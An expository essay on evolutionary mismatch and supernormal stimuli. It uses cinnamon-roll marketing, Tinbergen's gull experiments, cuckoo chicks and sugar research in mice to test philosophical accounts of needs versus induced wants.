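# Evolutionary mismatch, supernormal stimuli and the attempt to ground human needs in biology

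## Needs, wants and the appeal to biology

Evolutionary mismatch is the harm that arises when a trait that evolved in one environment operates in a different one. Biologists and psychologists use the idea to explain why animals and people pursue things that do them no good. It also bears on an older philosophical question about whether there is a biological basis for distinguishing what people need from what they have merely come to want. Some philosophers have tried to base the distinction on biology because a living body's requirements do not depend on fashion or opinion. This is difficult because the body's appetites respond to signals that sellers can produce.

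Cinnamon rolls are an everyday example. Fortune (2019) reported that Cinnabon, an American bakery chain, brings out fresh rolls every 30 minutes to keep the smell in the air and puts its ovens at the front of each shop. According to HuffPost, the company chooses sites in malls and airports, where people linger, and its president told the Wall Street Journal that franchisees have to buy ovens with "the weakest hoods possible". A traveller who ate lunch an hour ago walks past and wants a roll. The human appetite for sweet food is ancient, but this traveller wants a roll now, and this strongly, because the company arranged its ovens to have that effect.

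Researchers whose work Notre Dame Business describes see nothing unethical in a bakery's own smell making people crave bread. They object when shops add a scent that doesn't come from their products to influence customers without their knowledge. That may be the right line for honesty in selling, but it doesn't help with the traveller, who has already had lunch and still feels real hunger on smelling real rolls.

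An *induced want* is a want that exists, or is as strong as it is, because someone made or shaped it to profit from it. A *drive* is an evolved disposition to seek something, and a *cue* is the feature that triggers it. In the airport, the cue is a smell, and the benefit that such smells once signalled is energy.

### What it is to need something

People want many things they do not need, and sometimes do not want what they do need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the eating habits of young children as an example. Wanting something is a state of mind, but whether someone needs it depends on what happens to them without it. The entry also gives a reason to doubt that this distinction lasts. Refrigeration, central heating and internet access all began as things people merely wanted, and many now count them as needs. Perhaps a need is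 only a desire that society has come to expect everyone to satisfy, in which case advertisers could, over time, create needs as well as wants.

Philosophers who resist this conclusion usually begin by separating two uses of the word "need". In *To Have a Need*, Colton (2023) compares a smoker's need for a match to light a cigarette with a person's need for a friend, and points out that only the need for a friend matters when people decide what to do for one another. The need for a match is an *instrumental need*, which depends on an aim and disappears if the smoker gives up that aim. An *absolute need* is something a being must have to avoid being harmed, whatever its aims.

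The standard account of absolute need comes from the British philosopher David Wiggins. In an example that McLeod (2014) retells in *Absolute Biological Needs*, a man says he needs £200 to buy a suit. A friend can agree that the suit costs £200 and still tell him that he does not need the money, because he does not need the suit. To win the argument the man would have to show that he cannot get on without it, that his life will be blighted in some way. Wiggins turned this thought into a definition:

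*I need x absolutely if and only if, things being as they actually are, I avoid harm only if I have x.*

Colton restates the phrase "things being as they actually are" in terms of the futures that are realistically open from the present moment, given the laws of nature, the state of technology and what is morally acceptable. I need x if I have x in every one of those futures in which I escape harm. With □ for "in every such future", the condition is □(I am unharmed → I have x). There must also be at least one such future in which I am unharmed, since otherwise a doomed person would count as needing everything. Someone without shoes needs money for them, even though stealing a pair is possible, because Wiggins leaves out futures that are morally unacceptable.

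Colton thinks the account inadequate, partly because it leaves out things that reduce danger but are not necessary for avoiding harm. Most people would say that a driver needs a seat belt, yet in many open futures the driver goes without one and arrives safely. Colton therefore adds a second analysis, in terms of probability, to cover such cases. Philosophers also disagree about how bad a life must be to count as harmed. Elizabeth Anscombe set the threshold at flourishing, which others find too high. Wiggins's definition is precise about the link between need and harm, but any vagueness in "harm" makes "need" vague too.

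### The objection that every need hides an aim

Brian Barry and Antony Flew held that there are no absolute needs. Barry wrote in 1965 that one can always sensibly ask what a needed thing is needed for. Flew argued in 1981 that "What for?" is never an inept reply to someone who claims a need, and McLeod (2015), in *Two Philosophies of Needs*, quotes his examples: I need food and drink to maintain life and health, and I need a lift to get to Manchester in the morning. On this view the two sentences have the same form. Barry conceded that the ends of basic human needs fall within a narrow range, such as health, but he thought the need "still derivative" and only the ends worth discussing. If he was right, biology can list what keeps a body alive, but staying alive is itself an aim that a person may or may not have.

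Wiggins answered that the meaning of "need", in its absolute sense, already fixes the purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a baby that needs its diaper changed, where asking "what for?" would be bizarre and the answer would tell nobody anything new. This seems correct as a remark about English, but it is unlikely to persuade Barry, who could reply that there is still an aim, even if everyone takes it for granted.

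McLeod has a better reply, which does not depend on the meaning of a word. He grants that everything a being needs, it needs for something, but that something may be an outcome rather than an aim, which only an agent can hold. A plant without light withers, and that outcome follows whether or not the plant or anyone else aims to keep it alive. Anscombe had made a similar observation in 1958, that an organism has its needs whether or not I want it to flourish, though whether I act on them may well depend on whether I want that.

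Much depends on the meaning of "end", which Barry never defines. If only something with a mind can have an end, then trees need nothing, which is hard to believe. If an end can be any outcome that affects how well an organism does, then Barry and Flew can keep their formula, but it no longer follows that needs depend on what anyone wants.

The hunger striker is a good test of the two positions. Liss, a philosopher who ties all needs to goals, accepts that a man who intends to starve himself to death does not need food. McLeod argues that the striker does need food and knows it, and that his protest makes sense only because he needs it. Refusing to eat would put no pressure on anyone if it also removed his need to eat. This seems right, and it gives a useful mark of absolute needs. *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, by McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi, has since used it to define an absolute need as one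 that its bearer cannot give up, even by refusing to satisfy it.

### Needs without minds

So far this shows only that absolute needs are possible, but McLeod argues that biological needs are actual examples. The need for nutrition, he says, could have existed in a world where nothing was ever conscious, so it cannot consist in a desire or a purpose. Every organism has such needs, and most organisms have no desires. Even among people, many needs do not depend on choice. A person's need to breathe does not come from a decision or from the ability to breathe. A newborn baby has needs before it can form any aims, and it will never become a person with aims unless someone meets those needs. Human aims therefore depend on needs, which reverses the dependence Barry proposed.

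The appeal to biology is strongest for bare survival. McLeod distinguishes existence needs, which an organism must satisfy to stay alive, from welfare needs, which it must satisfy to avoid harm, and perfectionist needs, which it must satisfy to flourish. What an organism needs to survive is a purely empirical question, but what it needs to flourish depends partly on a view of what a good life for it would be, and for an adult human that includes psychological satisfactions. So biology alone can settle only the lower end of this scale, and many of the wants people argue about, such as those for company or esteem, lie higher up.

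We also can't tell how to meet a need just from knowing that it is biological. A *satisfier* is a particular thing that meets, or seems to meet, a need, as bread meets the need for food. In *A Theory of Human Need*, a discussion of Len Doyal and Ian Gough's book of the same name, Soper observes that even relativists seldom deny that everyone needs to avoid serious harm. They object to claims about which satisfiers everyone must have. People's bodies also differ, and only some people need kidney dialysis. McLeod notes that absolute needs limit their own satisfaction, since a person who needs to eat also needs not to overeat.

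McLeod's account of hunger is the part of his work that matters most for the traveller in the airport. He thinks hunger is only a sign of the need for food, not the need itself as one feels it. A man who needs to eat but has no appetite comes to no harm as long as he eats. In *Knowledge of Need*, McLeod (2011) extends the point to every need, arguing that people infer their needs rather than feel them, much as a doctor infers an illness from symptoms. He imagines a man, Al, whose medicine makes him as thirsty as anyone can be, although he does not need a drink. A patient with a stomach injury may need water but also need to avoid drinking it, however strong the urge.

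Usually the inference is sound. Someone who feels thirsty, and knows of nothing that would explain the thirst away, can reasonably conclude that it is time to drink. Al cannot, because he knows that his medicine explains his thirst. The smell of cinnamon rolls affects the traveller much as the medicine affects Al, but unlike Al, who has read the label, the traveller has probably never thought about oven hoods.

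### Galbraith, Hayek and the innate wants

McLeod's argument also helps to explain why biology seemed the right basis for distinguishing genuine wants from induced ones. If a need exists whatever anyone thinks about it, no seller can create it by changing what people think. It is then easy to suppose that sellers have no influence over the appetites that serve such needs either. On this reasoning, a want that comes from hunger must be the person's own, because hunger is older than advertising.

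The economist John Kenneth Galbraith took that step in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his book *The Affluent Society* (1958). He attacked the belief that a rich country should go on raising its output because people's wants remain urgent. He argued that a want can be urgent only if it originates with the person who has it, but production creates many of the wants that it satisfies. It does so passively, when one household's new car makes the neighbours want one, and actively, through advertising. American firms were spending about $110 billion a year on advertising by 1987, according to the book's later edition. Galbraith imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a craving for silk shirts or orange squash. One would applaud his efforts to find the shirts, unless he had cultivated the demons himself and every shirt stirred them up further. Galbraith called the reliance of wants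 on the process that satisfies them the *dependence effect*.

Galbraith exempted hunger, writing that a hungry man "need never be told of his need for food" and that no advertising agency can influence him. In his view, persuasion works only on people so far from physical want that they do not already know what they want.

Friedrich Hayek replied in a 1961 essay, which DiLorenzo (2025) reprints in *Hayek for the 21st Century*. He accepted Galbraith's premise but denied that anything followed from it. Hayek thought the innate wants were "probably confined to food, shelter, and sex". He argued that people learn to want everything else by seeing others enjoy it, and that if learned wants were unimportant because they are learned, all of culture would be unimportant. For example, nobody wanted novels before novels existed, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him. Schools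 deliberately instil such tastes in children, sometimes with the help of writers, and nobody thinks the result worthless.

Hayek also argued that no particular producer can *determine* a particular customer's wants. Producers try to shape what people want, but each is only one influence among many, and the customer still chooses between rival offers. He conceded that if a producer could deliberately determine those wants, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

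Hayek was plainly right that a want can be learned without being trivial, and any test that excludes literature along with silk shirts is a bad test. His argument about power is less secure, because it relies on rival sellers pulling the customer in different directions, and they may all pull the same way. HuffPost reports that the sandwich chain Subway also puts its ovens near the door, and that Panera, a bakery chain, has used a test oven with no hood. None of these firms decides what the traveller will buy, but together they make it rather likely that the traveller will want something to eat.

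Despite their disagreement, Galbraith and Hayek both treated the want for food as a given. Galbraith thought advertisers could not influence it, and Hayek put it first on his short list of wants that nobody has to learn. Galbraith could fairly answer that the traveller has had lunch and so is the sort of well-fed person he thought open to persuasion. But the ovens arouse hunger in that person, and hunger is an innate want. Neither man allowed for a want that is innate in kind but induced on a particular occasion.

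### Evolutionary mismatch

Evolutionary theory offers an explanation of how the combination arises. ProSocial World's *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (2024), a tutorial based on a series of scientific workshops in 2011 and 2012, describes mismatch with three terms: a trait (T), the environment in which it evolved (E1), and a new environment (E2). A mismatch occurs when T causes harm in E2 that it did not cause in E1. T was usually an adaptation in E1, but it may have been neutral or even harmful in some other way. The harm may be to *fitness* (success in leaving descendants) or to *welfare* (how well an individual's life goes for that individual).

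In the tutorial's clearest example, flying adult water insects find ponds by the polarised light that water reflects. Solar panels polarise light too, so healthy insects fly to the panels and lay their eggs there, where the eggs die. T is the attraction to polarising surfaces, E1 is a landscape where those surfaces were water, and E2 is a landscape with solar panels.

Li, Van Vugt and Colarelli (2018), in *The evolutionary mismatch hypothesis*, describe human cases in the same way. They treat an evolved psychological mechanism as a rule that turns cues into behaviour. One such rule might be to eat the sweetest thing available. This rule led people to energy and nutrients when the choices were fruit, yams and honey, but in a shop full of soft drinks and candy it leads them to a lot of sugar and little else.

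The three psychologists divide mismatches into two types. A mismatch is *forced* when a new environment is imposed on an organism. Many children become short-sighted, possibly because they spend their days indoors looking at books and screens instead of the varied, distant, moving sights that the growing eye evolved to receive. A mismatch is *hijacked* when an organism prefers a novel stimulus to the one it evolved to deal with, as when a child prefers candy to fruit. A stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural object is called a *supernormal stimulus*. Induced wants belong mostly with hijacked mismatch, because a seller has to offer something that people will choose. Hijacked mismatch can make people crave something they don't need. Forced mismatch can produce the opposite error, because a child whose eyes need distant views may feel no craving for them.

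Writers on mismatch disagree about whether harm is part of the definition. The tutorial includes it, but Li and colleagues hold that changed cues are enough for a mismatch, even if no one is worse off. They count contraception, for people who do not want children, as a mismatch with a desirable result for the individual. The tutorial's narrower definition suits a discussion of needs better, since absolute needs are also defined in terms of harm, but it makes calling something a mismatch depend on first judging it harmful.

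Critics of evolutionary explanation, most famously the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, complain that it is too easy to invent a past in which any present habit would have been useful. They call these inventions "just-so stories", after Rudyard Kipling's tales of how animals got their features. The ProSocial World tutorial replies that a just-so story is only an untested hypothesis, and that hypotheses about mismatch are as testable as others. That is fair up to a point, but it leaves the burden of testing the hypothesis on whoever proposes it.

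A claim of mismatch requires considerable evidence. According to the tutorial, a well-supported case identifies the population and the trait, ideally with some evidence that the trait is heritable. It shows that the trait existed in E1 and, if the trait is claimed to be an adaptation, that it promoted fitness there and how. It also shows that the trait does harm in E2, and how. Li and colleagues add that one must state the rule the underlying mechanism follows, the cues it evolved to take in and the behaviour it evolved to produce, and must show that either the cues or the results of the behaviour have changed.

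Researchers have done nearly all of this for the water insects. Horváth and colleagues measured how solar panels polarise light, found that they do so more strongly than water, and ran experiments in which several species chose the panels. Adding white borders that do not polarise light made the panels 10 to 26 times less attractive to the insects. Because the explanation correctly predicted this remedy, it is no longer a just-so story.

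Human cases rarely reach that standard. Researchers cannot breed people who dislike sugar and compare how they fare, so they rely on correlations and on the few populations that still live on largely pre-agricultural diets. Sometimes the correlations fit more than one theory. Li and colleagues cite the proposal that postpartum depression is a mismatch, brought on by modern conditions such as the lack of kin to help with a newborn. Another theory is that it is an adaptation that reduces a mother's investment in her newborn when circumstances are bad. The data available when Li and colleagues wrote supported both.

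Even a mismatch as well documented as the insects' shows only that a cue and a benefit that used to go together no longer always do. An insect needs water for its eggs and pursues polarised light, but solar panels also reflect polarised light. Where there are solar panels, the age and strength of the pursuit don't show whether it leads to water.

In people too, a product can supply the cue that a drive evolved to follow without the benefit the cue once signalled. A want with deep biological roots can therefore still be one that somebody manufactured for profit. Anyone trying to ground needs in biology must find some further test of a genuine need: that it has a natural limit, that people endorse it on reflection, that they come to harm if it goes unmet, that meeting it measurably satisfies them, or that the thing they seek still provides the benefit the drive evolved to secure.

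## Herring gulls, dummy eggs and cuckoo chicks

Most of the evidence that a cue can attract an animal more strongly than the thing it stands for comes from experiments on birds. A herring gull chick begs by pecking at its parent's bill, which is yellow with a red patch near the tip, and the parent then regurgitates food. In the 1930s and 1940s, biologists offered chicks altered and artificial heads to find out which features of the bill the chicks respond to. The best known of them is Niko Tinbergen, a Dutch zoologist who shared a Nobel Prize in 1973 for his work on animal behaviour.

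### The red patch and the red rod

In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, Tinbergen (1948) describes an experiment in which Friedrich Goethe showed newly hatched chicks two stuffed gull heads. One had a naturally coloured bill, yellow with a red patch, and on the other Goethe had painted the patch yellow. Two chicks taken from the nest soon after hatching pecked 66 times at the red patch and 26 times at the other head. Two incubator chicks that no parent had fed also favoured the red patch. This suggests that the preference does not have to be learned, though four chicks is a very small sample. Goethe also saw chicks peck at cherries and at red rubber soles.

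Tinbergen thought this was typical of innate behaviour. An animal responds to only a few features of its surroundings, which he called sign stimuli. A robin defending its territory will attack a tuft of red breast feathers but ignore a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast.

Tinbergen then tested cardboard gull heads with patches of various colours. Later, he and a colleague, Perdeck, also altered the shape of the bill, in work they published in 1950. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, recounts that some of their models, such as one with a long, narrow bill, drew more pecks than a normal head. The most effective object looked very little like a gull; it was a slender, pointed red rod with three white bands painted around it just behind the tip.

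Textbooks simplify the history of the patch experiment. When Tinbergen moved to Oxford, he left his data sheets and models in Leiden, where the biologist Carel ten Cate later examined them (Machteld, 2013). In the original data, the chicks had pecked most at a black patch, not a red one. Tinbergen came to blame his method, because he had presented the red-patched head more often than any other, and he adjusted his figures to allow for this. Over the years, his descriptions of the experiment moved further from what he had done. A news story in *Nature*, quoted in *Taking science on faith* (2009), likened the study to an anecdote that became "slightly more legendary" each time he told it.

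Tinbergen never ran the corrected experiment, but ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) did in *Tinbergen revisited*. They first repeated his original design with replicas of his models, and red again did not rank first. When they presented every model equally often, red moved to first place and the others kept their order. In the original design, chicks had seen the red model more often than the others and had lost disproportionately more interest in it. Tinbergen had therefore guessed his error correctly, but he should not have reported the guess as a result. A measured preference can depend heavily on how often the animal has already met the stimulus.

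The red rod is a separate finding, and none of this counts against it. Other researchers have followed it up in other species, with mixed results. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, Hailman found that a standard bill drew significantly more pecks than a short or a rounded one, but not significantly more than a long, thin one. Ross-Smith tried to find out why lesser black-backed gull chicks on Flat Holm, an island in the Bristol Channel, peck at the rod more than at their parents' bills.

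Tinbergen and Perdeck had proposed that a chick crouching in the nest sees the bill from below, so the patch looks long and thin. Ross-Smith's experiments gave this little support. Their idea also doesn't explain why the chicks of some gulls that have no red patch show the same preference. Ross-Smith found some evidence that chicks prefer the rod because it resembles food. Worms and small fish are often thin, reddish or striped, and her chicks chose food items that shared features with the rod. But she could not rule out a third possibility, that the preference is an accident of how the chick's nervous system works.

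Conover and Miller observed in 1981 that chicks call to models of a gull's head but are fairly quiet with the rod, even while they peck at it hard. If the chicks take the rod for a worm, as the food hypothesis proposes, the standard description of it as an exaggerated parent is wrong, though they are still pecking at an object that cannot feed them.

### Oversized eggs

Ground-nesting birds are also easy to deceive about eggs. Tinbergen and his colleague Booy found that herring gulls would sit on objects of many sizes and colours as long as the objects were rounded, and that they accepted blue, yellow, black and white eggs equally readily. Red eggs were an exception, because gulls throw red objects out of the nest. A gull with a red wooden egg would begin to sit down, then stop and peck at it. If it managed to sit, it settled, because it could no longer see the egg's colour and felt only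 its shape.

Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends studied the question on a much larger scale. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, he painted about 200 dummy eggs with different patterns and also made glass, square and giant ones. He and his students then replaced real eggs with dummies in a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. Ross-Smith lists herring gulls, oystercatchers, greylag geese and pied flycatchers among the birds that respond more strongly to eggs of certain unusual sizes or colours than to normal ones. Dewey (2007) describes how a gigantic egg triggers the movement a goose uses to roll a stray egg back into its nest.

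A bird may accept a giant egg without preferring it to a normal one. Tinbergen warned that a highly aroused animal will respond to almost anything, including both good and bad dummies. To show that an egg is supernormal, an experimenter has to find that the bird responds more strongly to it than to a normal egg under the same conditions.

### How an exaggerated cue can win

Supernormal stimuli work partly because cues add up. Male grayling butterflies pursue passing females, and they respond most to a model that is dark, fluttering and close. Tinbergen found that he could make a white, gliding model more attractive either by painting it dark or by making it flutter. The response depended on the total strength of the cues, regardless of which ones supplied it. He thought human appetite worked in a similar way, since the sight of food, lively company or an attractive table can each increase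 it. A real object seldom has every cue at full strength, but someone making an artificial one can strengthen them all at once.

This does not explain why the response to a single cue should keep rising as the cue is exaggerated beyond anything found in nature, a question biologists have discussed since at least Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*. Selection can shape a response only over the range of cues that an animal's ancestors met, because only there have animals that responded wrongly left fewer descendants. An animal's response to cues outside that range is a by-product of whatever mechanism worked well within it.

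An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a bird's eggs vary in size from 5 to 7 units, with 6 as the typical size, and the only other objects near its nest are pebbles of about size 4. The bird must sit on eggs and leave pebbles alone. Its nervous system does this with two tendencies, each of which spreads to similar objects. An attraction to eggs has strength 10 at size 6 and loses 1 for every unit away from it. An aversion to pebbles has strength 6 at size 4 and loses 1.5 for every unit away, until it reaches zero. For an object of size *x* the response is therefore

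*R*(*x*) = (10 − |*x* − 6|) − max(0, 6 − 1.5|*x* − 4|).

| Size of object | Attraction | Aversion | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (pebble) | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 (smallest egg) | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 (typical egg) | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 7 (largest egg) | 9 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 8 (dummy) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 9 (dummy) | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 10 (dummy) | 6 | 0 | 6 |

If the bird sits on anything that scores above 4, it sits on every egg and no pebbles. Another bird whose response peaked at 6 could do no better, so selection would not favour it. But the first bird will prefer a dummy of size 8 to any egg it could lay. Its peak lies above the natural range because the objects to be avoided were all smaller than eggs. This can also happen if large objects were present but sitting on them did little harm. If there had been large stones near the nest instead of pebbles, the peak would have moved towards smaller sizes.

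The preference for size also has a limit in this example, since a dummy of size 10 scores lower than a typical egg. Real preferences can have limits too, and Ross-Smith describes them as directional but not necessarily open-ended.

Psychologists call a learned version of this effect *peak shift*. An animal that has learned to respond to a rewarded colour and ignore a similar, unrewarded one will often respond most to a third colour, which is further from the unrewarded colour than the rewarded one is. As Ross-Smith reports, Stefano Ghirlanda and Magnus Enquist argued in 2003 that peak shift and supernormal responses are essentially the same thing. In both, a response to familiar stimuli generalises to new ones, and they differ only in how much of the response the animal had to learn.

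Researchers therefore need to measure the cue's range in nature, as they have partly done for gulls. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* reports that differences in patch size within the natural range strongly affect how intensely chicks beg.

### Why drives follow cues

An animal that wanted only to leave descendants, and knew how to, would not be fooled by a wooden egg. *Information, evolution and utility*, by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), argues that evolution did not produce such an animal because it would have to know too much. Mutations can easily make an animal like carrots a little more, and the liking will spread if carrots are good for the animal. A brain with built-in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on health is much harder to evolve. Nor can an animal learn by trial and error which nutrients lead to healthy births in time for the knowledge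 to be useful.

They make the argument precise with a simple model. An animal has a chance *p* of surviving to reproduce if it eats, and a chance *q* if it does not. It cannot observe these chances and has to estimate them from signals. Call the true advantage of eating Δ = *p* − *q*, and the animal's estimate of that advantage δ. The animal puts a value of 1 on success, and may also put a value *y* on eating for its own sake, so it eats when *y* + δ > 0. The value of *y* that leaves the most descendants satisfies

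E[Δ | δ = −*y*] = 0.

The animal should be undecided exactly when eating and not eating are, on average, equally good for it. If its estimates are accurate where they matter, the best *y* is zero, and it eats only because it understands what eating does. Otherwise, a liking or dislike for food corrects its estimates.

In one of their examples, *p* varies evenly between 0 and 1 and the animal reads it perfectly. Its chance without food is always 1/3, but its signal about that chance is noise, also spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the animal estimates that the two options are equal, eating is actually better by 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 on average. More generally, when it estimates the advantage of eating at *t*, the true advantage averages 1/6 + *t*/2, which is zero at *t* = −1/3. The best *y* is therefore 1/3. The animal does best if it likes food enough to eat even when it estimates that eating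 will lower its chance by up to 1/3.

This means that the intensity of a drive was not a direct measure of need, even in the environment where the drive evolved. In the model, the strength of a liking depends on both the size of a benefit and the animal's mistakes about it. An animal may have no liking for a vital action if it understands what the action leads to. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that an animal that likes sex and knows how to get it doesn't have to like courtship as well.

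The model also applies to the traveller who smelled cinnamon rolls after lunch. Samuelson and Swinkels ask why a steak on the table should be harder to resist than one in the freezer. An ancestral hunter could judge fairly reliably whether a hunt was dangerous, but he could infer little from a few good years about whether a famine was coming. He would have done better to trust his judgement about hunting and distrust any thought that he could safely leave food uneaten. An appetite that grows when food is at hand would have led him to eat despite such thoughts. The economists remark that cookie shops fill malls with the smell of baking because it stirs this appetite.

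They argue that the resulting inner conflict is not simply a mismatch with modern life, because temptation by nearby food was useful in the past. If they are right, the traveller's hunger is a drive working as it evolved to. The bakery only has to put the traveller in the situation that triggers this drive, many times a day, without exaggerating anything.

### Cuckoos and solar panels

The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of other birds, such as reed warblers, which then feed the cuckoo's chick. Ross-Smith calls this a natural example of a supernormal stimulus, because the chick's large, colourful mouth and intense calls stimulate the foster parents more than their own chicks do, though she notes that not all the evidence agrees. The case still shows how an *optimiser*, any process that keeps changing a signal to raise some measure, can work without a designer or any knowledge of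 the animals that respond to the signal. Cuckoo chicks whose calls brought more food were more likely to survive and pass those calls on to their descendants.

One cuckoo chick sounds like a whole brood of warblers. This is far more noise than one chick should make, but it is within the range a warbler hears from a nest. Before there were cuckoos, a warbler that heard loud begging had several hungry young of its own, and bringing more food was the right response. A signal can therefore exploit a drive while staying within the cue's natural range, provided that responding to the cue no longer brings the usual benefit.

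The cuckoo's success has limits, because hosts evolve too. Holen and colleagues modelled the contest in 2001 and found that hosts keep accepting the parasite's signal only if it stays below a certain intensity. Any such defence takes many generations to evolve, far longer than a shop needs to change its display.

Water insects that lay their eggs on solar panels are also following a cue, in this case polarised light, but no optimiser has shaped the panels to attract them, and nobody profits when they do. *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* reports that the light reflected by water is between 15 and 90 per cent polarised, depending on conditions. Solar panels polarise light more strongly than water does, so they exaggerate the cue.

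That makes the remedy easy to accept. The white borders that Horváth and colleagues tested reduced the panel's performance by about 1.8 per cent, according to Enviweb's summary of their study. The experiment measured attraction, not the effect on reproduction, so it doesn't show how much harm the borders prevent. For some water insects, the effect depends on whether the white lines break up the dark surface as well as how much of it they cover. A panel maker might well give up 1.8 per cent of output to spare the insects. A firm whose income depends on the attraction itself has much less reason to reduce it.

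### Barrett's extension to people

The psychologist Deirdre Barrett has done the most to apply these findings to humans. In *Supernormal Stimuli: How Primal Urges Overran Their Evolutionary Purpose* (2010), she argues that exaggerated cues govern people's behaviour as powerfully as that of other animals. In *The Scientist*, she suggests that readers who laugh at deceived birds should look at their own wars, health problems and love affairs. She treats junk food as an exaggeration of the sugar, salt and fat that people evolved to seek, and television as one of social cues such as laughter and smiling faces.

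Barrett's *Supernormal Stimuli* (2016) keeps the usual definition, which compares a stimulus with its natural counterpart. Popularity does not show that a product meets this definition, since people may buy a snack because it is cheap or because it is the only food at the station. To establish that a product is a supernormal stimulus, researchers would have to identify the cue, show that people have an evolved response to it, and find that the response is stronger to the product than to the natural object when price, availability and familiarity are equal. Familiarity alone can reverse a ranking of stimuli, as the problem with Tinbergen's red patch shows.

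Ordinary choices can also mislead us about what prompted them. Tinbergen and his colleagues offered female grayling butterflies a mixture of normal males and males without scent organs, and the females accepted both kinds equally often. When the researchers presented each kind separately, the normal males did markedly better. Apparently the scent of one male had aroused females that then mated with another. Similarly, a shopper made hungry by the smell of bread may buy crisps, and we would learn nothing from that sale about what in crisps stimulates appetite.

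Learning is a more serious difficulty for Barrett. Tinbergen describes experiments by Seitz in which a male cichlid raised alone courted objects as crude as a silvery ball. Males raised among other fish ignored every model and courted only live females. Ross-Smith's gull chicks also adjusted their pecking quickly with experience. Humans learn far more than fish or gulls, so we cannot assume that an evolved preference survives unchanged in an adult. It may survive when the harm comes too late or too gradually for anyone to connect it with the cue.

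The best evidence would come from an equivalent of the white borders. If researchers removed or weakened the cue without changing the rest of the product, and people then wanted the product much less, there would be good reason to think the cue was responsible.

Even then they would not have shown that the product is bad for anyone. Costa and Corazza compared 776 artistic portraits with photographs of people of the same age and sex, and found that the artists had made eyes and lips larger and rounder. This fits the idea that people respond to exaggerated faces, although the study measured what artists paint and not how viewers react. It would be odd to conclude that looking at the portraits harms anyone. An exaggerated cue is a reason to doubt that a strong want reflects a need, but whether the thing wanted does harm has to be settled case by case.

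## Sugar and ultra-processed food

Researchers have tested food more thoroughly than any other human case, because they can choose everything a volunteer eats for several weeks and weigh the leftovers. But it is hard to separate needs from induced wants in the case of food, since everybody needs to eat and almost anything sold as food contains something the body can use.

### What sweetness signals

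Sweetness is a cue for sugar, which all animals can use for energy. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) speculate that the sweet receptors of humans and rats evolved in environments with little sugar and are not adapted to the high concentrations in modern diets. The average American ate less than 10 pounds of sugar a year in the 1800s and now eats more than 100, according to *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference* (Tan, Sisti and colleagues, 2020).

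Sweet food was not scarce everywhere in the past. Honey is about four-fifths sugar, whereas a typical soft drink is about one-tenth. The anthropologist Frank Marlowe and his colleagues reported in 2014 that nearly all foragers in warm climates eat honey. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, both men and women rank it as their favourite food, and it supplies a substantial share of their energy. If human ancestors ate honey too, soft drinks are well within the range of sweetness they knew, and sugar concentration alone doesn't make these drinks a supernormal stimulus. The bigger difference is the effort needed to get the sugar. Hadza men climb tall baobab trees and break into the nests of stinging bees to get honey, whereas getting a can of cola from a vending machine takes almost no effort.

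A better argument for exaggeration is that some modern foods combine properties that seldom occur together in nature. Krupa, Gearhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Food Addiction*, point out that natural foods tend to be rich in carbohydrate, like fruit, or in fat, like nuts, but seldom in both. Chocolate, ice cream and pizza are rich in both, and together the two may affect the brain more than the sum of their separate effects. Cassidy and Tong (2017), in *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity*, cite the psychologist Steven Pinker's description of strawberry cheesecake as combining the sweetness of ripe fruit, the creaminess of nuts and meat, and the coolness of fresh water. This resembles Tinbergen's finding that cues add up, though Cassidy and Tong admit that researchers still disagree about what separates a supernormal stimulus from an ordinary one.

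Sugar also differs from a wooden egg, because a person who drinks a cola gets the energy that sweetness signals, while a gull that sits on a wooden egg gets no chick. That person may not need the energy, however. The drink's 140 kilocalories would help a hungry forager, but they do nothing useful for someone who has just had lunch, and over the years they may do harm. Sweetness still predicts sugar well, but it has become a poor guide to whether more sugar would benefit the person.

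### The gut's own sugar signal

Parts of the body other than the tongue also detect sugar. Tan and colleagues gave mice two bottles, one containing glucose and the other an artificial sweetener, at strengths the mice initially found about equally attractive. Within 24 hours their preference had shifted markedly towards glucose, and by 48 hours they were drinking almost nothing else. Mice without working sweet receptors made the same switch, although they could taste neither the sugar nor the sweetener.

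The researchers traced the signal from the intestine, along the vagus nerve, to a group of cells in the brainstem. When they silenced those cells with a toxin, mice still chose sweetened water over plain water, but they never came to prefer sugar to sweetener. In another experiment, they made these cells respond to a drug and added the drug to whichever of two flavours, grape or cherry, the mice liked less. After two days, the mice's preference for that flavour rose from 18 to 61 per cent.

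A mouse therefore gets a second signal after swallowing a sweet food, which can correct the first. But the gut also relies on a cue. Tan and colleagues found that mice learned to prefer a modified glucose that their bodies cannot burn, because it activates the same intestinal sensor as ordinary glucose. The mice developed no such preference for fructose, which supplies energy but does not activate the sensor.

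Other experiments suggest that this is only part of the mechanism. *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing* reports that mice much prefer flavours paired with ordinary glucose to flavours paired with modified glucose, so burning the sugar seems to matter too. *Learning of food preferences* notes that in several studies animals still learned to prefer glucose after their vagus nerve was cut below the diaphragm. Nearly all this work is on rodents, and *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* cautions that the findings do not establish that the same mechanisms determine what children choose to eat.

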